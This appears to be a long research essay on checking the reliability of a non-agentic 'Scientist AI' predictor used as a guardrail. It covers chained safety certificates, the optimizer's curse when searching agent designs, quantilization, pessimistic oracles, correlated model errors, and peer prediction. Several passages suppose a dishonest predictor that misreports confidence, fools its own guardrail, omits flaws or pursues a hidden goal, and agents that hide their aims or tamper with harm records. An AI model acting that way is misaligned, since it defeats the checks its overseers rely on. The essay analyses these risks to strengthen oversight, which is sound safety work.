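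In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues intend the predictor to judge itself in one respect. They would use established methods for estimating a trained model's errors to put an interval around each probability, and make the guardrail stricter when the interval is wide. This helps with honest mistakes caused by too little computing power, but not with a predictor that misreports its confidence along with its answers.

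### A guardrail that relies on what it guards

The guardrail relies on the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of harm. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves a dangerous training recipe. The evidence supports an estimate that releasing the approval would raise the risk of harm from 1 to 20 per cent, a rise of 3.2 in the log-odds. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 should withhold it. But the same error could lead the predictor to estimate the risk after release at 1.2 per cent, a rise of only 0.18 in the log-odds, and the guardrail would then release the approval.

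Bengio and colleagues avoid this circularity in their theorem. The guardrail calculates with the Predictor's probabilities, but the theorem uses the true posterior to define a dangerous Predictor, so a Predictor that fools its own guardrail still counts as dangerous and the bound covers it. Trust in the Predictor therefore comes from the argument about training, not from the guardrail's approval. The wider safety argument also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, although the theorem's bound does not depend on this. Only the Predictor offers an estimate of the posterior, so a laboratory that asked it to check this assumption would again be relying on the Predictor's report about itself.

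The 2025 plan adds a second instance of Scientist AI to judge whether revealing the first one's answer would do harm. This works well for the problem it was designed for, true answers that are dangerous to publish, such as one that helps somebody make a toxin, because an honest predictor can recognise that danger in its own output. It works much less well against false answers if the two instances share the same weights. Under the plan, identical queries should return identical results. The second instance faces a different question, but a mistaken belief about how deception arises would affect both answers. If each check misses one dangerous recipe in ten, two independent checks miss one in a hundred, while two that always fail together still miss one in ten. A separately trained predictor might do better, but the 2026 paper leaves open whether its safety argument holds when several Predictors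 interact.

### Ten certificates in a row

The 2025 plan would use Scientist AI to help people design safe superintelligent agents, on the grounds that "we would be able to trust it". A laboratory is unlikely to stop at one agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how a system that has passed its checks can become a component of a larger system, which then needs checks of its own. When one agent succeeds another, the certified agent also helps certify its successor.

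Suppose the predictor certifies one agent, that agent certifies a second, and so on until there are ten certificates. Each is right 95 per cent of the time, provided that the one before it was right, and the errors are independent. The probability that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A laboratory that saw only the last certificate, which is 95 per cent reliable, would be badly misled. The mistakes also don't cancel out, because one dangerous agent anywhere in the chain can approve successors that share its aims. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole chain, the laboratory would need each certificate to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

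A common cause of error makes the chain more likely to hold, the opposite of its effect on the guardrail. If all ten certificates fail together or not at all, the whole chain holds 95 per cent of the time. This is little comfort, because in the other 5 per cent of cases every agent in the chain is dangerous and no certificate gives any warning.

The laboratory could shorten the chain by having the original predictor certify every agent directly. A mistake about the third agent would then not affect the judgement of the fourth, and the tenth would be 95 per cent likely to be safe. But the predictor would have to judge agents far more capable than those in its data, so its reliability would probably fall below 95 per cent.

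The laboratory could also ask the predictor at the outset how likely the tenth agent is to be safe, given that each agent will certify the next. An honest predictor would take the accumulated risk into account and return about 0.60. A certificate that reads only "safe" leaves out this doubt, so laboratories that pass verdicts from one system to the next should pass on the probabilities too.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to have successors, trained on larger datasets. If each predictor certified the next, the calculation for the chain would apply. If people instead checked that each training run met the theorem's conditions, trust in a new predictor wouldn't depend on the old one. That trust would still depend on the same theorem each time, so a false assumption in the argument would affect every generation.

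### Löb's theorem and trust between equals

Logicians have found a related obstacle for systems that rely on proof. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, concerns any theory T that can do basic arithmetic and describe its own proofs. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the theory proves it.

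*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), applies this to AI systems that build other AI systems. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is acceptable, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves acceptable is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, it can have that guarantee only for actions that it can already prove acceptable itself. It could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, but each later successor would then need a weaker theory than the one before, losing some reasoning power each time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, which they considered only a partial solution, and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities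 should decide whether to modify itself.

Like a logical theory, a predictor can't establish its own reliability by consulting itself. Trust also shrinks along a chain of theories, because a theory can't prove that an equally strong theory is sound, and along a chain of certificates, because errors accumulate.

The parallel fails because Löb's theorem is about proof, and a predictor doesn't need proof. It can give a probability of 0.95 to the claim that its successor is well calibrated without contradicting itself. In another 2013 paper, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system of probabilities can be correct about its own probabilities to within any margin, however small. Bengio and colleagues want something similar from their Predictor, which should correctly judge whether a posterior probability is below a limit, except when the posterior equals the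 limit. For example, if the Predictor's answers are always within 0.01 of the posterior, then an answer of 0.03 means that the posterior is below 0.05, but someone still has to establish that the answers are that accurate.

The laboratory is also outside the system. It can study the predictor's training and behavior, which the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example can't do for its successor. The Löbian obstacle is therefore no reason to think people can never trust a predictor. Getting around the obstacle wouldn't be a reason to trust one either, since a dishonest predictor could have consistent beliefs about itself.

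### Circles that do no harm

A laboratory can safely use some answers from a predictor it doesn't trust at all, because it can check them without the predictor. For example, it can check a complete proof that a monitoring program stops on every input, even if a dishonest system wrote the proof. The laboratory still has to read the statement being proved carefully, because a monitor can stop on every input without catching anything.

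A working test is similar. The predictor might give a high probability to the claim that the coding agent cheats whenever a task mentions a deadline. The laboratory can run the agent on the same tasks with and without deadlines, and if the agent cheats only when there is one, the laboratory has found a real flaw. The same applies to predictions that people can soon check, such as the result of tomorrow's experiment. Even questions about the predictor's own answers can be useful if the predictor could fail them. If it gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.4 to a paraphrase, at least one of the answers is wrong. In Titelbaum's terms, the laboratory could lose this investigation, so it learns something if the predictor passes.

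The laboratory can trust answers like these one at a time, but a dishonest predictor could still choose which ones to give. It might report nine real flaws in an agent and leave out the tenth. Suppose the laboratory asks it to search for flaws in an agent that has a 50 per cent chance of having one. If there is a flaw, an honest predictor would find it 80 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one would never report it. If the laboratory is 90 per cent sure that the predictor is honest, a report of no flaws raises the chance that the agent has none from 50 to only about 78 per cent. The laboratory could confirm a reported flaw by running the test.

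## What happens when many agent designs are searched for the safest score

Getting one more probability from a predictor takes almost no time or money compared with running a test, so a laboratory that trusts its predictor will probably evaluate many candidate agents. It could use a generator to write a thousand training recipes, get a risk estimate for each, and train the one with the lowest estimate. Even if the predictor is honest and forecasts single designs fairly well, this search can select a design that is much more dangerous than its estimate suggests.

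### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for business decisions, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, an option is more likely to come top if its error is favourable. On average, the chosen option therefore turns out worse than its estimate.

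In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With 30 such options it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

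Now take the thousand recipes. Put the average design's safety at 0, and let both the true safety of the designs and the error in the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's estimate is about

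3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between designs and half from error, so on average half of the winner's lead is real, and its true safety is about 2.3.

The search still helps, because the winner is much safer than an average design, but the winner's score overstates its safety. Suppose that one unit of safety lowers the log-odds of harm by one, and that the average design carries a 10 per cent risk. The winner's score then implies a risk of about 0.1 per cent, but its true risk is typically about 1.1 per cent. A laboratory with a limit of 1 per cent would release the winner if it trusted the score.

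### Searching an exact posterior

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as uncertain evidence, combining it with a prior by Bayes' rule, and ranking the options by their posterior means. If the prior and the assumptions about error are right, the winner's posterior mean is unbiased, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which every posterior mean already takes into account. In the example, each design's posterior mean is half its estimate. The winner's is 2.3, which is what the laboratory gets on average.

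The Predictor in LawZero's design is meant to match a posterior. If it did so exactly, a design chosen for its posterior risk of 0.1 per cent would have a 0.1 per cent risk under the posterior's own model, however many designs the laboratory had searched. The danger in choosing the design with the safest score comes from approximation error and from wrong assumptions in the posterior.

Wrong assumptions can be hard to notice. If the predictor corrects its estimates assuming that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, when the real figure is 1, it multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, instead of by 0.5. It then reports 3.7 for a winner whose true safety is about 2.3. Its reports are still right on average across all thousand designs, because it overrates the good designs as much as it underrates the bad ones. The error matters only for the top designs, because the search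 chooses from those.

The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues is meant for harms that need many coordinated errors, so it does not cover a search through many agent designs for the safest score. Scattered errors may do little damage when nobody chooses among them, but the search picks out whichever errors make a dangerous design look safe. The Predictor's errors can then cause harm without being coordinated.

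### When most designs are dangerous

Suppose a generator proposes a million designs, of which only 1,000 are safe. A laboratory screens them with the predictor, which approves 90 per cent of the safe designs and 0.1 per cent of the dangerous ones.

| | Designs proposed | Designs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 900 |
| Dangerous | 999,000 | 999 |

Of the 1,899 approved designs, 999 are dangerous, or about 53 per cent. The check is a good one, raising the share of safe designs from 0.1 to 47 per cent, but a laboratory that treated approval as proof of safety would be wrong slightly more than half the time. To cut the dangerous share of approved designs to 1 per cent, the check could approve only about one in 110,000 dangerous designs.

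If half of the million designs were safe, the same check would approve 450,000 safe designs and 500 dangerous ones, so only 0.1 per cent of the approved designs would be dangerous. A laboratory that had tested the check on such a mixture might correctly report that its approvals were 99.9 per cent reliable, but that figure would be far too high for the generator's designs.

An exact posterior would avoid this mistake by accounting for how rare safe designs are, and would give an approved design a probability of about 0.47 of being safe. But nobody knows how rare safe designs are among those a generator would propose for an agent more capable than any yet built. A predictor that learned from the agents people chose to build and publish would probably start with too high an estimate of the share that are safe, since people tend to discard the worst designs early.

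### Why good calibration on ordinary designs is not enough

The safest score found in a search is still right on average if the designs searched come from the same source as those in the calibration test and the predictor is calibrated at every score. Neither condition is likely to hold.

A calibration test contains few designs with extreme scores. In the thousand-design example, only about one ordinary design in 1,700 would score 4.6 or more, so a test on 200 ordinary designs would probably include none. The laboratory would then be relying on the predictor for extreme scores after testing it mostly on moderate ones.

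The search can also turn up kinds of designs that the test never covered. Suppose one ordinary design in 10,000 has a feature that the predictor misreads, so that it reports a risk of 0.01 per cent when the true risk is 50 per cent. A calibration test on 1,000 designs has a 90 per cent chance of missing the feature. A search finds it easily because the misread designs have the lowest reported risks. In the table, the two middle columns ignore misread designs and use the earlier assumptions about safety and error.

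| Designs searched | Winner's estimated safety | Winner's true safety | Chance that the search includes a misread design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 63% |

If the generator learns which designs the predictor approves, the predictor will misread more than one in 10,000 of its designs, so the danger will be greater than the last column shows.

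### What experiments have measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models, though for the quality of answers instead of the safety of agents. It studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "true" scores. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its choices, then generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that the small model scored highest.

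As n increased, the true score rose, peaked and fell. It followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how quickly the gain reverses. If α were 1 and β 0.25 (invented values), the true score would peak at 1.0 with about 150 candidates and drop to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000.

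Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which holds in its training data but fails for very long answers. Misread designs are the equivalent for agents. Random error like that in the thousand-design example can't explain the fall. For random error, Gao and colleagues derive the same rule that gives the halving, in which the real share of a winner's lead is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. If this were the only effect, the true score would keep rising with more search, only more slowly than the estimate.

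Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the formula may fail for more capable systems.

More recent work measures how much search a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true scores and much smaller models learning from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed scores, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

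√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of search, measured like d². For a choice of the best among n candidates, K is close to ln n − 1. The gain therefore stops growing once K passes roughly log M, and more data help only slowly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40 per cent.

The experiments fit this well. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, while a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. A fit to log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the true scores. A laboratory can't do that with designs it has not built, so it would have to decide when to stop searching without seeing whether true safety had begun to fall.

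Aouad and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 to 2025 on pessimistic scores and groups of reward models, which can reduce the damage. In a related 2026 analysis, Marklund and colleagues find that an agent optimising for outcomes over a large enough space will perform catastrophically with high probability. None of these studies tests a predictor's forecasts about agent designs. If their results apply to such forecasts, a laboratory with safety records for only a few dozen comparable agents should search very few designs.

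### Shrinking the scores and searching less

Correcting the estimates by Bayes' rule gives the laboratory a more realistic figure for the winning design. The correction doesn't change which design wins if all the estimates are equally reliable, but it can if some are much less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar design scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and a novel one scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2. With the same prior as before, the familiar design's posterior mean is 2/(1 + 0.25), or 1.6, and the novel one's is 3/(1 + 4), or 0.6, so the laboratory should choose the familiar design.

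A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The objection is serious for agents, because the prior has to describe how much the safety of untried designs varies. Shrinking scores toward the prior also corrects only for errors of the expected size. A design with a reported risk of 0.01 per cent and a true risk of 50 per cent would still rank as the safest after any ordinary correction.

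Searching fewer designs helps against misreading. In the table, going from 1,000 to 10,000 designs raises the winner's true safety by only 0.4, but it raises the chance of including a misread design from 10 to 63 per cent. A laboratory therefore loses little by stopping early, but it has to fix the number of designs in advance and count every design that anyone considered, including those that a generator discarded after running them through the predictor.

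### Choosing at random among the better designs

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more systematic way to limit search in her paper on "quantilizers" (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). She was concerned about agents that maximise a goal that leaves out something people care about, such as an agent that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary options, ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q.

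With a million designs and q = 1 per cent, the laboratory would pick one of the best-scoring 10,000 at random. Each design is then at most 1/q, or 100, times as likely to be chosen as in the base distribution. If one in 10,000 designs in the base distribution is misread, the chance of choosing a misread one is at most 1 per cent. Picking the single best-scoring design would almost certainly select a misread one, since the million designs include about a hundred of them.

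When the estimates contain only random error, quantilizing gives a less safe design than choosing the highest scorer. On the earlier assumptions, a design picked at random from the top 1 per cent has an average true safety of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the highest scorer of a million. Choosing the highest scorer of 100 random designs gives an average of 1.8, and it also makes any design at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, so quantilizing is only slightly better than a short search.

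Both methods multiply the risk of the base distribution, so they work only if ordinary designs are already very safe. If an ordinary design has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that the predictor can't foresee, the guarantee for q = 1 per cent is a risk of at most 10 per cent. If only one design in a thousand is safe, as in the example of the million designs, the bound is above 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. *When to use quantilization* describes an agent that learns its goal from a human teacher, and assumes that the teacher may overlook some possible failures but ought not to overlook the mistakes people often make themselves. That is reasonable when the base distribution consists of things people have done many times, but people have no long record of building agents more capable than themselves.

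### A judge that took no part in the search

A laboratory can also have a separate judge score the winner. If this judge's errors are independent of the predictor's, they don't tend to favor the winner. The judge's estimate then averages 2.3, and the drop from the predictor's 4.6 reveals the curse. But if half of the variance of the judge's errors comes from a source it shares with the predictor, its estimate averages about 3.4, which shows only about half of that drop.

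In the example where only 1,000 of a million designs are safe, 900 safe designs and 999 dangerous ones pass the predictor's check. An independent second check with the same error rates would approve 810 of those safe designs and only about one of the dangerous ones, reducing the dangerous share of approved designs from 53 to about 0.1 per cent. If the second check shared some of the predictor's mistakes and so approved a tenth of those dangerous designs, the share would be 11 per cent.

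The second judge also becomes less useful the more it is used. If a laboratory rejects the winner and keeps trying the next design until the second judge approves one, it is searching against both judges together. The automated researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues partly fitted their methods to the test in the same way. Building a judge with different errors is a separate problem, which searching makes more urgent.

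### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the most pessimistic theory that the data still leave plausible, instead of the average over theories. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk could hide that member's warning, but the highest estimate is never below the correct one.

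The method ranks theories from most to least probable to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the laboratory considers a design under three theories of how agents acquire goals.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm from the design |
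|---|---|---|
| Agents learn the intended goal | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Agents learn harmless shortcuts | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Agents learn to hide their aims | 0.02 | 30% |

The average risk is 0.81 per cent, which is within a limit of 1 per cent. If α is 0.009, the method keeps all three theories, because the last theory's weight of 0.02 is more than 0.009 of the total. The pessimistic estimate is 30 per cent, so the guardrail refuses the design. If α were 0.05, the method would drop the last theory, the pessimistic estimate would be 0.5 per cent, and the guardrail would approve the design.

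If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set and the pessimistic estimate is never below the true risk. For example, if the true theory had a prior of 0.2 and the laboratory accepted a δ of 5 per cent, α would have to be below 0.01 for this guarantee to hold.

The pessimistic estimate suits a search better than any of the other remedies because its guarantee covers every design at once. It can be too low only if the true theory drops out of the set, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening whether the laboratory considers one design or a million. The prior does not have to be accurate, as long as it gives the true theory some probability.

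The method also offers some protection against designs that conceal harm. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, and another whether anyone records it. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so earlier evidence can't separate them. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If the theory about actual harm treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can refuse a design that would tamper with them.

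The drawback is excessive caution. A detailed theory of the world might take thousands of bits to describe, and a prior that halves with each bit would give it a tiny probability. The required α would then be so small that the set would include extremely pessimistic theories, and the guardrail might refuse every design. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They tested the method in a simulated game with ten actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. With α near 0 the guardrail rejected almost every action, and with α near 1 explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories. But the game drew its true theory from the same distribution that the guardrail used as its prior, so the average was already correct, and the test could not show how much pessimism helps when the prior is wrong.

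The guarantee also assumes exact posterior probabilities, but a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors and how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the estimate. A search for the safest design would exploit such loopholes even if no agent intended to. If one design in 10,000 received a pessimistic estimate that was far too low, a search of 10,000 designs would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such design.

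## Checking the predictor by independent means

A search can exploit loopholes in a predictor's estimates, so a laboratory needs other checks that don't have the same loopholes. The predictor's assessment of its own estimates adds no evidence. The laboratory can consult other predictors, score their answers against each other, or rely on people and proof-checking programs. Lu and Bengio also expect the predictor to work alongside "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". A control is less useful the more often it fails in the same cases as the predictor.

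### Several predictors

If a warning from any one of three predictors stops a training recipe, a dangerous recipe gets through only when all three miss it. If each predictor misses 1 per cent of dangerous recipes and their misses are independent, one dangerous recipe in a million (0.01³) gets through. If a tenth of each predictor's misses are shared by all three, those shared misses alone let through one in a thousand. Adding predictors that miss the same recipes would not lower that figure.

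Predictors can share misses even if they have nothing in common except the task, because some recipes are hard for everyone to judge. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software, where one system writes code and another looks for flaws. The same formula applies to two predictors:

P(both miss) = (miss rate of the first) × (miss rate of the second) + covariance.

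The covariance measures how much the same recipes are hard for both predictors. Suppose one dangerous recipe in 50 is hard, and each predictor independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each then misses 1 per cent of dangerous recipes overall. But two predictors both miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the 0.01 per cent you would get by multiplying their miss rates. Three predictors all miss one dangerous recipe in 400.

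A 1986 experiment found this effect in people. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating, then ran every version on a million random test cases. Twenty-four versions failed at least once, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared faults came from particular geometric calculations in the task.

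### How often language models make the same mistake

There is no trained Scientist AI to test, but researchers have measured how often ordinary language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

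*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of others. Each judge favoured models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67 per cent of the time, although Llama was the more accurate of the two (51 per cent against 41 on the multiple-choice version).

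The result closest to a predictor's job comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions that Metaculus had already settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. When n forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

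n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent forecasts would. For three models this comes to about 1.2. With unlimited models it would approach 1/0.77, or 1.3. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be worth 2.1 independent forecasts.

Part of the 0.77 arises because all three models are scored against the same outcomes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two excellent forecasters who both give a coin toss a probability of 0.5 make identical errors. The figure therefore overstates how much the models' flaws overlap, but it is the right one for judging how much a second opinion reduces the error.

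A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single predictor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. A laboratory that cares most about missed dangers should therefore let a single warning stop a recipe. However, false alarms add up too. If each predictor wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe recipes, independently of the others, three predictors would stop 14 per cent of them and 15 would stop 54 per cent.

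### Training predictors to differ

Choosing models that differ helps reduce shared failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how different 38 models were by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their replies to open-ended prompts. They then measured how often each pair failed in the same way on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Comparing the meanings of the replies instead gave almost no difference. A laboratory could use the compression method to pick an ensemble, a group of models to consult together, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

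A laboratory that trained its own predictors could go further by deliberately making them different. Ghanem points out that using another vendor's model is not enough, because vendors typically train on overlapping public data. The table lists what LawZero's design would let a laboratory vary. The contextualizer is the software that sorts raw text into facts and claims.

| What could differ | Example of an error the predictors would otherwise share | Difficulty of varying it |
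|---|---|---|
| Data | The research literature repeats a mistaken theory of how agents learn to deceive | High: there is only one such literature, and splitting it leaves each predictor with less evidence |
| Prior | Theories on which agents are honest get too much weight because they are shorter to describe | Low, but nobody knows which prior is right |
| Contextualizer | A company's claim that its agent is safe enters the data as a fact | Moderate: separate teams could write separate versions, but each would probably use a language model to sort the records |
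| Architecture | The network can't represent some pattern in an agent's behaviour | Low, but the gain may be small |
| Team | Nobody thinks to test for a certain kind of failure | Moderate: people with similar training make similar mistakes, and every team needs the money for a full training run |

A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that even a model without the usual transformer design may not be different enough to provide an independent check. Differences in training data matter most for alignment questions but are the hardest to achieve, because every predictor would learn about agents from the same few years of experiments.

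Different priors also change what a disagreement means. Suppose two predictors have the same data, and one gives a recipe a 0.02 risk while the other gives it 0.4. If they have the same prior, at least one of them is far from the posterior. If their priors differ, both answers could be correct posteriors. In that case the data do not settle the question, which is a good reason to run an experiment before training the agent.

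To measure whether a checker is independent of the system it checks, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on that system's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If a predictor missed 2 per cent of planted flaws but 10 per cent of the flaws in one generator's designs, the ratio would be 5, and the predictor's approval of those designs would deserve much less weight. Ghanem has not yet run this test.

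### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

Peer prediction rewards honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody knows. Economists devised it for surveys and crowdsourcing, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applied it to language models. The method relies on the idea that an informed, honest answer helps an observer predict others' answers. For example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

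Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The score for source s, whose answer the expert sees, is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts. Say that three predictors have each written an assessment of a training recipe. The expert gives the second predictor's assessment a probability of 0.5 before reading the first predictor's, and 0.8 afterwards. The first predictor then earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If its assessment had misled the expert into lowering the probability to 0.3, it would have earned −0.51. (Real probabilities for long answers are minute, but only the ratio matters.)

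Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior. A second theorem allows priors to vary within limits, provided the pool of participants and experts is large enough.

The experiments compared peer prediction with the common practice of asking a model to judge answers directly. The judge did worse than random guessing at telling deceptive answers from honest ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger than the expert. In another experiment, training with peer prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter expert restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost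 when it was trained to deceive. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends heavily on what it reads, and a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions.

The method has several weaknesses as a check on a predictor:

- It can fail when deceivers are not in the minority. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured the deceivers once they made up half the group. A smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.
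- It works best where questions have definite answers. Across subjects, the correlation between the scores and true accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about what counts as deception may be closer to the humanities.
- It can't detect an honest mistake that all the participants share, because their answers would still predict each other well.
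- The theorems concern participants that try to earn a high score. A predictor with a hidden goal might accept a low score in order to get a particular agent approved.

Using the scores to train a Scientist AI would also conflict with LawZero's consequence-invariant training, which does not allow rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. The scores reward an answer for its effect on another model's predictions. Peer prediction therefore fits LawZero's plan better as a test than as a training signal.

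Another approach is to look for truth in a model's internal activations. Some methods search for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, on the theory that this pattern tracks truth. They need no human labels, so they can't simply learn to repeat human mistakes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested such methods under more realistic conditions, along with methods that learn from easy labelled examples and apply the result to hard ones, and found none of them reliable.

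One difficulty is that truth may not be the most prominent pattern. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. A predictor could similarly represent researchers' beliefs about an agent more prominently than the facts about it.

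Most methods were also poor at recognising malicious computer commands when 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe ones. A laboratory would be in the same position if it had many examples of safe agents and hardly any of dangerous ones. The methods' confidence was about as high for political opinions as for arithmetic, so a laboratory could not use it to tell whether a question had a definite answer. Combining many such detectors helped only partly.

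### Sealed predictions

People can check some of the predictor's answers by waiting for the result. In a sealed prediction, the predictor gives its probability before an experiment, and someone outside the project keeps it secret until the result is in. The experimenters don't see the forecast, so it can't influence how they run the experiment or interpret the result. The laboratory can also publish a hash of the forecast file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

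The models in Spiro's study answered questions that were already settled, and some of the answers were probably in their training data. He flagged 27.1 per cent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models had been extremely confident and right. Excluding those questions worsened GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.242. But it also worsened the score of Metaculus's human forecasters, from 0.084 to 0.100, although they had made their forecasts before the questions closed. Some of the flagged questions were therefore probably just easy. Nobody can cleanly separate leaks from easy questions afterwards, but sealing the forecasts before the questions are settled avoids the problem.

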